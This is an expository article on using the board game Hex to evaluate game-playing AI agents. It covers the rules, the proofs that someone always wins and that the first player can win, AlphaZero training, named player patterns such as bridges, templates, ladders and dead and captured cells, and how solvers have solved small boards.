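# Hex as a test game for analysing game-playing AI: perfect play on small boards and the players' named concepts

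## What is Hex, and why would anyone test an AI system on it?

Hex is a board game for two players, who take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagonal cells. Each player owns one pair of opposite edges and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. The Danish poet and mathematician Piet Hein invented the game in 1942, and John Nash came up with the same game at Princeton in 1948. Hex has long been popular with people who write game-playing programs. More recently, researchers have used it to study what such programs have learned, because computers can work out which player wins a position on a small board with perfect play, and players have named many of the patterns that decide games.

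### What a win rate leaves out

The usual way to judge a game-playing program is to count its wins against other programs. But a program that beats every available opponent may still make mistakes that those opponents are too weak to exploit. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) argues that matches and ratings measure strength against a particular set of opponents, provide no absolute reference, and reveal little about how accurately a program judges positions.

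A strong player can still be far from perfect. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) distinguish superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs, from perfect play, which means choosing an optimal move in every legal position. They trained agents on Connect Four, a game with an exact solver, and recorded 60 games of self-play. The agents chose a move that the solver rated best 78.5% of the time, but they made errors in every game, with the first coming around the second move on average. Some of these errors may only have delayed a win, because the solver's scores also reflect how quickly a win arrives. But in the game they plotted move by move, the score swung repeatedly between won, drawn and lost.

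*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) argues that performance alone cannot show whether a system is "right for the right reasons", and that this makes its behaviour in new situations hard to predict. A Hex program might complete a connection because it recognises the pattern or because its search happened to land on the move, and its score would be the same. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know which moves are right and have some idea of what a good reason would look like.

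### The rules

Hex is played on a board with n rows and n columns. Black owns the top and bottom edges, and White owns the left and right edges. Each corner cell belongs to both edges that meet there. Black moves first. Stones stay where they are placed, so a game lasts at most n² moves.

Write a cell as (row, column), counting rows from the top and columns from the left. The cell (r,c) touches six others:

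- (r,c−1) and (r,c+1) in its own row
- (r−1,c) and (r−1,c+1) in the row above
- (r+1,c−1) and (r+1,c) in the row below

A Hex board can therefore be drawn on squared paper. Each square touches the four squares that share a side with it and the two along one diagonal. For example, (3,3) touches (2,4) and (4,2), but not (2,2) or (4,4). Squares along an edge have fewer neighbours, and the two sharp corners, (1,1) and (n,n), have only two each.

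Players name a cell by its column letter and then its row number, so their b5 is (5,2) in (row, column) notation. Seymour's strategy guide, *Hex*, concentrates on the 13×13 board, the most popular size on the website where Seymour usually plays. Researchers tend to work on much smaller boards.

Moving first is a large advantage, and human players correct for it with the swap rule, also known as the pie rule. Once Black has placed the first stone, the second player may take over Black's side, so the first player has a reason to open with a move that is neither too strong nor too weak. In an equivalent version, the players keep their colours, and White may replace the black stone with a white one. The stone's row and column are then exchanged, because White is connecting in the other direction, so b5 becomes e2, or (5,2) becomes (2,5).

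Research programs often omit the swap rule. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which trained Hex agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, omitted it for simplicity and had each pair of agents play twice, switching colours between games.

### Why somebody always wins

A full Hex board contains a winning connection for exactly one player. The players cannot both have one, because a black chain from top to bottom cuts the board in two, and a white chain from left to right would have to cross it.

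Showing that at least one player has a connection is harder. *Infinite Hex is a draw* (Hamkins and Leonessi, 2022) sketches an argument by the mathematician David Gale. The argument takes a board filled in any way and adds a line of stones just outside each edge, in that edge's colour. A path starts at the top-left corner, where the black and white borders meet, and follows the lines between cells into the board, keeping black on its left and white on its right. Three cells meet at every junction. The path arrives between two of them, so the colour of the third determines which way it turns. Each step is also determined when the path is traced backwards, so the path cannot run into itself. Because the board is finite, the path must come out at another corner.

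If you come out at the top right, the white stones on your right connect the left edge to the right edge. If you come out at the bottom left, the black stones on your left connect the top to the bottom. You cannot come out at the bottom right, because the black border would be on your right there and the white border on your left.

The argument that every game of Hex has a winner depends on the board's hexagonal cells. On a chessboard, four squares meet at each corner, so two black and two white stones placed crosswise can block both players. Bonnet, Jamain and Saffidine (2016) point out in *On the Complexity of Connection Games* that playing by Hex rules on a square grid easily leads to draws. The absence of draws in Hex also makes results easy to score.

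### Why the first player can always win, in theory

Hex always ends and has no draws, so one player must have a winning strategy from the empty board, meaning a set of replies that wins against anything the opponent does. This follows from a theorem that Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 for finite games in which both players see everything. Nash showed that the first player has the winning strategy.

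His proof, the strategy-stealing argument, relies on the fact that an extra stone in Hex never hurts its owner. Adding a black stone may complete a black chain, but it cannot break one. Selinger (2021), in *On the combinatorial value of Hex positions*, calls this property monotonicity and notes that a player allowed to pass would never gain by doing so.

1. Suppose that White, who moves second, has a winning strategy.
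2. Black places a first stone anywhere and from then on ignores it. With that stone out of mind the board is empty and White is about to move, so Black can act as the second player.
3. Black now follows White's supposed strategy. It is a recipe for joining left to right, so Black exchanges the colours and reflects the board, reading (r,c) as (c,r). The reflection preserves which cells touch.
4. At some point the strategy may call for the cell where the ignored stone already stands. Black then plays on any other empty cell and ignores that stone instead.
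5. The strategy wins and the spare stone does no harm, so Black wins. But White was supposed to have a strategy that always wins, and both players cannot win the same game. White therefore has no such strategy, which leaves Black with one.

According to Bonnet and colleagues, the argument that the first player has a winning strategy works because Hex is symmetric between the players and an extra move never hurts. The argument fails for Slither, a related game in which players may also shift their stones, because an extra stone there can turn a win into a loss. In Hex with the swap rule, the second player has the theoretical win instead, because one side is winning after the first stone and the second player can choose that side.

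The proof doesn't show which opening moves win, and some lose. In step 2, Black can start anywhere, but only under an assumption that the proof then shows to be false. Selinger reports that nobody knows an explicit winning strategy for boards of 11×11 and up, even though the theorem guarantees one exists.

If an agent being tested plays Black from an empty board of any size and loses, it must have made at least one mistake, but finding out where requires the true values of the positions along the way.

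### How hard is it to find the right move?

In 1981 Stefan Reisch proved that deciding who wins from a given Hex position, on a board of arbitrary size, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. Most complexity theorists believe that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time, which is a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If they are right, no program can quickly find the winner from every position on every board, because the number of steps needed for the hardest positions grows too fast as boards get larger.

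By contrast, an efficient algorithm can find the winner of any position in Bridg-It, a related connection game in which players draw lines between dots (Demer and Selinger, 2025, *On 3-terminal positions in Hex*).

Reisch's theorem, though, is about how the difficulty of Hex grows with the board, so it doesn't rule out solving small boards. Boige and colleagues estimate that a 7×7 board has roughly 10²² possible positions, which is too many for a generic search, but they had an exact solver that avoids most of the work by exploiting the structure of Hex connections. Bonnet and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a player can win within a fixed number of moves need not take explosively more computation as the board grows, though the algorithm behind their proof is far too slow to use.

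Reisch's hard positions are partly filled boards. Bodwin and Grossman (2019) observe in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* that a talented player starting from an empty board might win without ever reaching a hard position. They prove that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard for a broad class of games in which strategy stealing applies. Hex belongs to this class, but the result does not show that the problem is PSPACE-hard for Hex itself. Proving that would be difficult because there is only one empty board of each size, and a proof that a problem with so few cases is PSPACE-complete would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. Nobody has found a simple recipe for winning from the empty board, but one may exist.

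### How an AlphaZero agent learns

Jones trained those Hex agents with AlphaZero, and Lovering and colleagues later examined several of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which starts from random play and needs only the rules, with no human games.

Its central component is a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each move, that serves as a first guess at what to play. The value, v, estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In a game without draws, a value of 0.8 corresponds to a 90% chance of winning.

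The agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) before each move rather than playing straight from the policy. The search explores possible continuations selectively. Each simulation works down the tree of moves from the current position, favouring moves to which the policy gives high probability, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves that the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that value to the averages of the moves that led there. Jones's agents ran 64 simulations per move. The search then converts its visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the original policy.

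Training turns this improvement into a loop. The agent plays games against itself, choosing moves by search, and records π at each position along with the final result z, which is −1 or +1 in Hex. An optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises value estimates that differ from the actual result. The second pulls the policy towards the moves the search rated highly. The last, weighted by a constant c, keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better training games.

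In this design, the policy may favour a move that the search rejects, so a test has to specify which of the two it is measuring. The training loss also doesn't reward quick wins, so an agent with a won game may play moves that delay the win. Such a move is still correct if the position remains won.

### What an Elo rating measures

Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's progress with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a player who is d points ahead should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, or 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

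Jones describes two limitations of Elo ratings. Adding the same constant to every rating changes no prediction, so a rating on its own doesn't show how far a player is from perfect play. Elo also relies on strength being transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. That assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings carry no information. On small Hex boards, at least, Jones could solve the first problem by setting the rating of perfect play to zero and measuring all other ratings relative to it. A rating measured this way is still an average over whole games and doesn't identify which move lost a game.

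### The case for Hex

Jones wanted a game whose difficulty was easy to adjust, which in Hex can be done by changing the size of the board. The rules are also short enough to run fast on graphics processors, and they have no special cases, such as castling in chess, that tend to cause bugs. Lovering and colleagues chose Hex for other reasons, which relate more directly to whether an agent's moves are right and why it makes them.

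Hex is a complex game, but perfect-play baselines exist for smaller boards. MoHex, a program from the University of Alberta, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, the size on which Lovering and colleagues tested their agents. At that size, researchers can compare an agent with perfect play as well as with other agents.

Hex players have also studied and named recurring patterns, and Lovering and colleagues took nine of them from Seymour's guide and a website by David King. Beginners learn many of these early, such as the bridge, a link between two stones that share two empty neighbouring cells. The named patterns give a researcher something definite to look for inside a network, although an agent could in principle play well using others that nobody has named.

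Finally, Hex lets researchers test an agent's behaviour against clear expectations. If Black can win only through a bridge and White plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells, Black must play in the other or lose. A researcher can set up such a position, give it to the agent and mark the reply as a pass or a fail.

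## What do Hex players' terms mean, and which of them can be proved?

### The bridge

Black stones at (3,4) and (5,3) do not touch each other, but both touch (4,3) and (4,4). While those two cells are empty, the stones form a bridge, and White cannot separate them as long as Black replies to any White move in either cell. The proof is that if White plays in one cell, Black can play in the other, which connects the stones. If White plays in neither, Black can connect them at any time by filling one.

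A stone at (r,c) can form a bridge with a stone on any of six cells: (r+2,c−1), (r+1,c+1), (r−1,c+2), (r−2,c+1), (r−1,c−1) and (r+1,c−2).

Pairing also works for several links at once, as long as no cell belongs to two pairs. On a 5×5 board, black stones at (2,4) and (4,3) are enough to win if six other cells are empty:

- (1,4) and (1,5), either of which joins (2,4) to the top edge
- (3,3) and (3,4), which make a bridge between the two stones
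- (5,2) and (5,3), either of which joins (4,3) to the bottom edge

Whichever of the six White takes, Black takes its partner. The rest of the board doesn't matter.

Programmers call a link of this kind a virtual connection. Henderson and Hayward define it in *Probing the 4-3-2 Edge Template in Hex* as a second-player strategy for connecting two cells, which works even if the opponent moves first. Its carrier is the set of empty cells that the strategy needs. A bridge has a carrier of two cells, and the winning connection on the 5×5 board has a carrier of six.

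Players more often talk about templates, which are patterns of stones and empty cells with a known outcome. Most templates are virtual connections, though some guarantee only a ladder, a forced run of moves along an edge. Seymour shades the empty cells in every diagram because they are part of the template too. The templates are minimal, meaning they contain no spare cells, so every intrusion needs a reply.

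### When bridges overlap

Two bridges that are each sound alone may not both hold. Suppose Black has stones at (3,4), (4,5) and (5,3), and White has one at (4,3). The bridge from (3,4) to (4,5) needs (3,5) and (4,4) to be empty, and the bridge from (4,5) to (5,3) needs (4,4) and (5,4) to be empty. White plays (4,4), which intrudes on both. Black can save the upper bridge at (3,5) or the lower one at (5,4), but White then takes the other cell and cuts the other bridge.

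Seymour concludes, as a rule of thumb, that templates in a connection should not share empty cells, but adds that extra stones or space can sometimes rescue a connection that breaks this rule. For example, without the white stone at (4,3), the same three black stones form a template called the wheel, and White cannot separate any of them. If White plays (4,4), Black can play (4,3), which joins (3,4) to (5,3). The stone at (4,5) can then join them through either (3,5) or (5,4). If White plays one of the outer cells instead, Black takes (4,4), which touches all three stones.

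So an overlap is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that a connection is broken. Programs that solve Hex need exact rules for when they may combine two connections.

### The crescent, the trapezoid and the span

An interior template links stones anywhere on the board. Besides the bridge and the wheel, Seymour recommends learning three templates with four stones each. The table shows them in the middle of a board, with every listed cell empty at the start.

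| Template | Black stones | Empty cells | Black's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent | (3,3), (4,5), (5,3), (5,4) | (3,4), (3,5), (4,3), (4,4) | Answer (4,3) with (3,4), which has a bridge to (4,5). Answer anything else with (4,3). |
| Trapezoid | (3,3), (3,5), (5,3), (5,4) | (3,4), (4,3), (4,4), (4,5) | Pair (3,4) with (4,3), and (4,4) with (4,5). |
| Span | (4,3), (5,3), (4,6), (5,5) | (3,4), (3,5), (3,6), (4,4), (4,5), (5,4) | Answer (5,4) with (3,5), which has a bridge to each side. Answer anything else with (5,4). |

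Pairing alone is enough for the trapezoid, but the crescent and the span need a little more because the right reply depends on where White intrudes. In the span, for example, Black's main threat is to join the two sides directly at (5,4). White's only serious try is to take that cell, and Black then goes around it with two bridges that share no cells.

Only some of the patterns that work have names. Seymour's guide lists six named and four unnamed four-stone interior templates, and none of its five-stone templates has a name.

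### Edge templates

An edge template guarantees a link between a stone and one of its owner's edges. Seymour suggests thinking of each edge as a line of stones in its owner's colour. A stone on the second row then has a bridge to the edge. On a 9×9 board, a black stone at (8,5) reaches the bottom through (9,4) or (9,5). The guide calls this Template A-2. Templates with the same letter share a theme, and the number gives the row of the stone furthest from the edge.

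Template A-3 starts one row further back, with a stone at (7,5) and eight empty cells. Checking eight intrusions one at a time would be tedious, so players look for two separate ways to connect:

1. Black plays (8,4), which touches (7,5) and reaches the edge through (9,3) or (9,4).
2. Black plays (8,6), which has a bridge back to (7,5) through (7,6) and (8,5), and reaches the edge through (9,5) or (9,6).

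Black has two plans, one using three cells and the other using the remaining five. White can interfere with only one plan in a single move, so Black carries out the other. Players call this proof by reduction, because each plan turns a large template into smaller ones they have already proved.

Reduction gets harder as the stone moves away from the edge. In Template A-4, with a stone at (6,5), Black threatens to play (7,4) or (7,6), and either move would reach the edge by Template A-3. But both plans need (9,4), so Black needs a separate answer to a white stone there. *A Beginner's Guide to Hex* (2021), which Seymour co-wrote, works through that case. Correct replies also become hard to find when the stone is farther from the edge. Selinger's online catalogue, *Hex templates*, includes a sixth-row template in which one intrusion has only one winning reply, which the catalogue describes as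 "non-obvious".

### A ladder, with and without an escape

Often a player can threaten to reach an edge again and again without getting there. Seymour gives an example on an 8×8 board. Black has a group coming down from the top, with its lowest stone at (6,5). White has stones on either side of it at (6,4) and (6,6), and another below at (8,4). Players call this formation a bottleneck. Black cannot force a way through, but can start a ladder:

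1. Black plays (7,5) and threatens (8,5). White blocks at (8,5).
2. Black plays (7,6) and threatens (8,6). White blocks at (8,6).
3. Black plays (7,7), and White blocks at (8,7).
4. Black plays (7,8), and White blocks at (8,8).

Black has no more room on the right, and turning left doesn't help. After Black (7,4), White (8,3), Black (7,3), White (8,2), Black (7,2), White (8,1), White holds the whole bottom row, which connects the left and right edges. White has won just by answering Black's threats.

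Suppose Black already has a stone at (7,7) when the ladder begins. Black plays (7,5), White blocks at (8,5), and Black plays (7,6), which touches the stone at (7,7). Black can connect that stone to the edge through (8,6) or (8,7), and White cannot take both. Players call a stone that connects a ladder to the edge in this way a ladder escape.

The attacker can leave the ladder at any point, while the defender has to answer every threat. But once the ladder is forming, it is usually too late to add an escape, since the defender can respond by blocking the ladder's path. A late escape can still work if the stone also makes a second threat. In a version of the position with more room on the left, Black plays (7,2), which would be an escape for a ladder running left. White blocks the ladder at (7,4). Black then plays (5,3), which bridges up to the main group and down to (7,2). Players call the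 move at (7,2) a ladder-escape fork.

Because of ladders, the pattern around a stone may not determine whether it connects. The bottleneck at (6,5) is the same in both versions of the 8×8 game, but whether Black connects depends on a stone two columns away. A ladder can run the length of an edge, so an escape near one corner can affect play near the other.

### Dead cells and the useless triangle

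Some cells are dead, meaning they don't matter to either player. In *Captured-Reversible Moves and Star Decomposition Domination in Hex*, Henderson and Hayward (2013) define a cell as dead if changing its colour would not change the winner, however the rest of the board is filled. All other cells are live.

Suppose White has stones at (4,3), (3,5) and (4,5). The first two form a bridge through (3,4) and (4,4). Black intrudes at (4,4), and White completes the connection at (3,4). Black's stone now has only two empty neighbours, (5,3) and (5,4). Any black chain through (4,4) would have to include both of these cells, but they are adjacent, so the chain would still be connected without (4,4). White would gain nothing from owning (4,4) either, because the white stones around it are already joined and touch both empty cells.

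Seymour calls the stone and those two cells the "useless triangle". If Black had intruded at (3,4) instead, the stone might have been useful on the other side. Players choose between a bridge's two cells partly for this reason.

In 1981 the mathematician Claude Berge asked what combinatorial properties might help to solve Hex puzzles. In response, Björnsson, Hayward and colleagues (2007) worked out properties of dead cells in *Dead Cell Analysis in Hex and the Shannon Game*.

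The definition of a live cell is exact, but it can be hard to apply because it refers to the whole board. A cell is live only if it lies on some minimal winning path, meaning one that would break if any of its cells were removed. Henderson and Hayward note that deciding whether a point lies on such a path is NP-complete for networks in general, and nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem. When they wrote, nobody knew how hard the problem was for networks that come from Hex positions.

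Deadness is hard to compute in general, so programs look for local patterns that prove a cell is dead, as Lovering and colleagues did for their dead-cell tests. A cell with four consecutive neighbours of one colour is dead anywhere on the board, and so is a cell with two adjacent white neighbours on one side and two adjacent black ones directly opposite. A cell that matches none of the patterns may still be dead.

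### Captured cells

A set of empty cells is captured by Black if Black can answer every white move inside it so that any white stone there ends up dead. Filling the whole set with black stones then doesn't change the winner.

The easiest example is the pair of cells below a second-row stone. On the 5×5 board, the black stone at (4,3) captures (5,2) and (5,3). If White plays (5,2), Black replies at (5,3). The white stone now touches Black's edge and the black stones at (4,3) and (5,3). Its two open neighbours, (4,2) and (5,1), touch each other, so it is as useless as the stone in the triangle. If White starts at (5,3) instead, Black replies at (5,2) with the same result.

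A bridge in the middle of the board is just as unbreakable, but its two cells are usually not captured. If White plays in one of them, Black can still connect the stones, but the white stone may stay live and help White elsewhere. A virtual connection guarantees only the link, whereas capture also makes any opposing stones in the captured cells useless.

Capture depends on who owns the edge. In the Game of Y, a relative of Hex on a triangular board, both players try to connect all three sides. *A Beginner's Guide to Hex, Part II* includes a game of Y that Seymour lost after missing a winning intrusion between a stone and the edge. Seymour attributed the mistake to being used to Hex, where that intrusion would have been pointless.

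Captures can also build on one another. Seymour shows that a black stone at (2,3), with the nearby corner empty, captures (1,3) and (1,4). Filling those cells with black stones captures (1,1) and (1,2), and filling these two cells then captures (2,1) and (2,2). The stone at (2,3) therefore captures six cells in all, so Black has no reason to prefer (2,1) or (2,2) to (2,3).

Filling in dead and captured cells doesn't change the value of any move elsewhere, but some other simplifications do. Fabiano and Hayward (2020) describe one of these, mutual fill, in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*. It adds stones for both players without changing the winner, but they warn that it can turn a losing move into a winning one, even on a 2×2 board. A researcher who judged an agent's moves on a board simplified by mutual fill could therefore misjudge some of them.

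### When a wasted move loses the game

A move to a dead cell changes nothing except whose turn it is, so it amounts to a pass. Henderson and Hayward prove that a move inside one's own captured cells amounts to a pass too. Whether this matters depends on the position. Because an extra stone never hurts, every Hex position belongs to one of three types:

- Black wins, whoever moves next.
- White wins, whoever moves next.
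- Whoever moves next wins.

Passing turns a win into a loss only in a position where whoever moves next wins. In any other position, the same player wins no matter who moves next, so passing doesn't change the result.

The 5×5 board shows both cases. Black plays (4,3), White plays (3,1) and Black plays (2,4), which completes the winning connection described earlier. If White then plays (1,1), outside the connection's carrier, Black can waste a move at (5,3), a captured cell, and still win.

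If White instead intrudes at (3,3), Black wins with (3,4). If Black replies at (5,3), White wins by taking (3,4), which can reach the right edge through (2,5) or (3,5). On the left, White can join (3,3) to (3,1) by playing (3,2). If Black takes (3,2), White plays (4,2), which reaches the left edge through (4,1) or (5,1).

Black plays the same cell in both games. The move doesn't change the result of the first game under perfect play, but it turns a win into a loss in the second, so an agent's moves to dead or captured cells can't all be counted as mistakes. Counting them is still informative, because a player with a winning strategy always has one that avoids dead cells. A player who keeps choosing dead cells may not recognise them, or may recognise them and have no reason to avoid them.

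### Advice that has no proof

Much of what players teach concerns the early game, when the board is too empty to trace all the connections. The main term they use here is influence, the effect a stone has on play around it. Seymour advises spreading stones out, taking corners early and avoiding the middle of one's own edge. On a 13×13 board, a black stone at (2,8) does little to block White, while one at (10,2), next to White's edge, is usually strong. The advice comes with reasons and examples, but it doesn't give a stone's influence a definite value that a program could compare with the right answer.

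Territory looks like a more exact term. Seymour first defines it as the empty cells next to a player's stones, but this definition fails for the useless triangle, because a dead stone also has empty neighbours. The amended definition counts only cells next to stones that could take part in a connection. A program could check that condition, but the check wouldn't measure how much the territory was worth.

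"Block from a distance" is general advice with exceptions, but whether a particular block works in a given position has a definite answer that a program can check. Suppose Black has a stone at (8,6) on a 13×13 board and is heading for the bottom. A white stone directly in front of it tends to fail, because Black has two cells ahead and White can fill only one. A white stone two rows down, at (10,5), lets Black bridge to the side. Seymour recommends blocking one row further back, at (11,4) or (11,5), a move known as the classic block.

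Seymour ranks the strength of connections by how many moves their owner needs to make them unbreakable: none for a template, one for a link that either player could settle by moving first, and so on. Each number is exact in principle, but positions soon become too complicated for a person to work it out, so players go by feel.

| Term | What a program could check |
|---|---|
| Virtual connection, including the bridge and other connection templates | Whether the owner has a reply to every intrusion |
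| Dead cell | Whether any filling of the board makes its colour matter; local patterns prove some cases quickly |
| Captured cells | Whether the owner can make every intruding stone dead |
| Ladder escape | Whether the attacker reaches the edge when the ladder is played out |
| Blocking distance | Whether a particular block works in a particular position, but not the general advice |
| Territory | Which cells qualify, but not what they are worth |
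| Influence | No exact definition to check |
| Good shape, meaning an efficient local arrangement of stones | No exact definition to check |

The terms at the top of the table can be used to test an AI agent against answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A test of influence would measure how far the agent agrees with human advice, and if they disagreed, the advice might be wrong.

### How players built the catalogue, and what engines have changed

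Players have recorded templates in books and on websites. The publisher of *Hex Strategy* describes it as the first comprehensive book on the game. David King's website and HexWiki both list templates. Seymour's guide, copyrighted 2019–2020, sorts edge templates into thirteen lettered series. *Hex templates* combines these online lists with Selinger's own collection, in sections that run from the second row to the ninth, and credits individual players for suggesting additions.

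Computers have found many dead and captured patterns beyond those players have named. Fabiano and Hayward started with patterns around a dead cell, removed some of the stones, and added small groups of stones and empty cells that let a player restore what was missing. They then checked whether a theorem still justified filling the cells. The method produced more than 100 new patterns of up to 37 cells. Few people would recognise such patterns during a game, but a program can match them automatically.

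Stronger engines cannot overturn the proofs of the bridge and Template A-3, but they have changed players' unproved advice. A popular early move is to place a stone near one of the board's two blunt corners. On a 13×13 board, players used to favour the cell five rows from each nearby edge, such as (5,9). *A Beginner's Guide to Hex, Part II* reports that the cell four rows from each nearby edge, such as (4,10), has become more popular, and attributes the change to very strong programs in the style of AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. The guide leaves open which cell is better on a 15×15 board.

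Players can now also look up numbers for questions they used to settle by experience. *Hex Opening Explorer* shows each opening continuation's chance of winning, as estimated by KataHex, a strong neural-network engine. *Hex Local Pattern Explorer* scores each reply to a small pattern on a scale where 0 is worth no more than a pass and 100 is the strongest local move. A typical score pools 24 evaluations by KataHex's network, run without search, and subtracts a baseline to reduce the effect of the edges and the rest of the board. Unlike a proved template, these scores are one network's estimates and can be wrong.

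## How is a Hex board solved, and which boards have been?

### Three meanings of "solved"

Strategy stealing proves that the first player can win from the empty board at any size, so Hex is solved in one sense. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) calls the 11×11 board "ultra-weakly solved" because of this proof, which doesn't show which moves win. A weak solution gives a strategy that wins from the empty board against any replies. A strong solution gives the winner of every position, including positions that good players would never reach.

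The difference between weak and strong solutions matters when testing an agent. A winning strategy for Black needs only one winning move in each position where Black is to play. If the agent chooses a different winning move, the stored strategy may not cover the resulting position, which then has to be solved separately.

Researchers who report solving the 9×9 board usually mean something between a weak and a strong solution. They know the winner after each of the 81 openings and have a winning strategy for each, but they have not listed the value of every position. Gao estimates in *Why Hex* that the board has about 10³⁷ positions.

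Boards with unequal sides are much easier to solve. On a board of n by n+1 cells, the player whose edges are closer together can win even when moving second, by dividing the cells into pairs and always answering in the other cell of the opponent's pair. *Solving 10x10 hex* (Pawlewicz and Hayward, 2013) shows the 21 pairs for a 6×7 board.

### The 3×3 board in full

Suppose Black opens on a 3×3 board and White replies in the centre, at (2,2). White's stone can reach the left edge through (2,1) or (3,1), and the right edge through (1,3) or (2,3). If those four cells are empty, White has a bridge to each side and wins. Black therefore loses by opening at (1,1), (1,2), (3,2) or (3,3), because each of these moves leaves all four cells empty.

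Black's other five openings do interfere with it, but White might have a different winning reply. Each opening therefore needs its own proof:

- **(2,2).** Black reaches the top through (1,2) or (1,3), and the bottom through (3,1) or (3,2).
- **(2,3).** Black reaches the bottom through (3,2) or (3,3), and has two plans for the top. The first is to play (1,3). The second is to play (2,1), which reaches the top through (1,1) or (1,2) and then gets to the bottom either directly at (3,1) or by joining (2,3) at (2,2). The two plans share no cells, so White cannot stop both with one move.
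- **(1,3).** This stone already touches the top. Black's first plan is to play (2,3), which reaches the bottom through (3,2) or (3,3). The second is to play (3,1), on the bottom edge, which then threatens to join (1,3) at (2,2). If White takes (2,2), Black plays (2,1) and reaches the top through (1,1) or (1,2). Again the plans share no cells.
- **(2,1) and (3,1).** Turning the board by half a circle swaps these cells with (2,3) and (1,3) and leaves each player's edges in place, so the same proofs work.

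The complete map of Black's openings is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Loses | Loses | Wins |
| Row 2 | Wins | Wins | Wins |
| Row 3 | Wins | Loses | Loses |

A map like this leaves open how short a winning chain the first player can guarantee, which Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026) study in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*. On the 3×3 board, the shortest chain the first player can guarantee is three stones, starting from the centre. On the 5×5 board, they prove that it is seven, confirming a conjecture Campbell made in 2004. Computers could already find the winner of any 5×5 position by then.

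### How a solver builds connections

The proofs for (2,3) and (1,3) combine small connections into larger ones. Programs do the same with two rules, which use both virtual connections and weak connections. A player can complete a weak connection only by moving first. *Solving 7x7 Hex* (Hayward, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) credits the rules in this form to Vadim Anshelevich, who used them in a Hex-playing program.

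The AND rule joins connections end to end. Suppose Black has a virtual connection from x to y with carrier A, and another from y to z with carrier B. The rule requires that the carriers do not overlap and that neither contains the far end of the other connection. If y is a black stone, then x and z have a virtual connection with carrier A ∪ B. If y is empty, they have a weak connection with carrier A ∪ B ∪ {y}, because Black must first play at y.

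The OR rule combines alternatives. Suppose Black has several weak connections between the same two ends, with carriers C₁, …, Cₖ. If no cell belongs to all of them, so that

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ = ∅,

then the ends have a virtual connection, and its carrier is the union of all the Cᵢ. Wherever White plays, at least one weak connection survives, and Black completes it.

After the opening at (1,3), for example, the empty cell (2,3) touches (1,3) and has a bridge to the bottom through (3,2) and (3,3). The AND rule turns this into a weak connection with carrier {(2,3), (3,2), (3,3)}. Black's plan at (3,1) uses the other five empty cells, so the carriers don't overlap and the OR rule combines the two connections into a winning virtual connection.

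An overlap between two alternatives in the OR rule is safe if and only if a third alternative uses none of the cells they share.

A program starts from neighbouring cells and applies the two rules repeatedly, a procedure called H-search. Hayward and colleagues point out that the rules miss some virtual connections, and that the number they generate can grow exponentially with the number of cells. Anshelevich's program worked best when it stored only about 40 connections for each pair of ends. Choosing which weak connections to combine is also hard, because finding the set with the smallest total carrier is NP-complete.

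Finding more connections isn't always worth the time. Pawlewicz and Hayward restricted the form of new connections to avoid redundant ones. Their program found fewer connections than before but solved positions 2 to 10 times faster.

### The must-play region

H-search alone rarely proves a win from an early position, so the solver also has to try moves. It uses the connections H-search has found to work out which moves it can skip.

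On the empty 3×3 board, White threatens to play in the centre and win. The threat needs five cells: the centre and the four cells beside it that lead to White's edges. Black loses by playing anywhere else, so these cells are Black's must-play region. If White has several winning threats, Black must play in a cell that belongs to all of them, though even that move may lose.

The region shrinks as the solver works. Hayward and colleagues give an example from the 7×7 board, where the first player opens at b6:

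1. The second player has 48 possible replies, but H-search finds two winning threats by the first player, and only 13 cells belong to both.
2. The solver tries the reply c4 and eventually proves that it loses. The proof gives the first player another winning threat, which uses neither c4 nor b5. The solver can now rule out b5 without trying it, which leaves 11 replies.
3. The solver continues until the first player's threats have no cell in common. The second player then has no winning reply, and by the OR rule the union of the threats is a winning virtual connection for the first player.

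The search tree for this proof had 197 positions. At one point the solver tried a losing move before a winning one. Trying the winning move first would have cut the tree to 97 positions.

### Cells the solver can fill or skip

Solvers also fill dead and captured cells with stones, which leaves fewer moves to consider and can help H-search find a win sooner.

A third kind of cell is dominated. One move dominates another if it wins whenever the other does, so the solver can ignore the dominated move as long as it considers the dominating one. On a 5×5 board with (4,3), (5,2) and (5,3) all empty, Black never needs to try (5,2) or (5,3), because a stone at (4,3) captures both and so is at least as good.

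Hayward and colleagues measured how much these triangles at the edge reduced the search. Their solver needed 1,196 positions to solve the 7×7 opening b7. Without filling captured cells or applying the rule about dominated moves, it needed 824,796. Most of the reduction came from filling. One 6×6 opening took 1,770 positions with both features, 1,793 with filling alone and 48,240 with neither.

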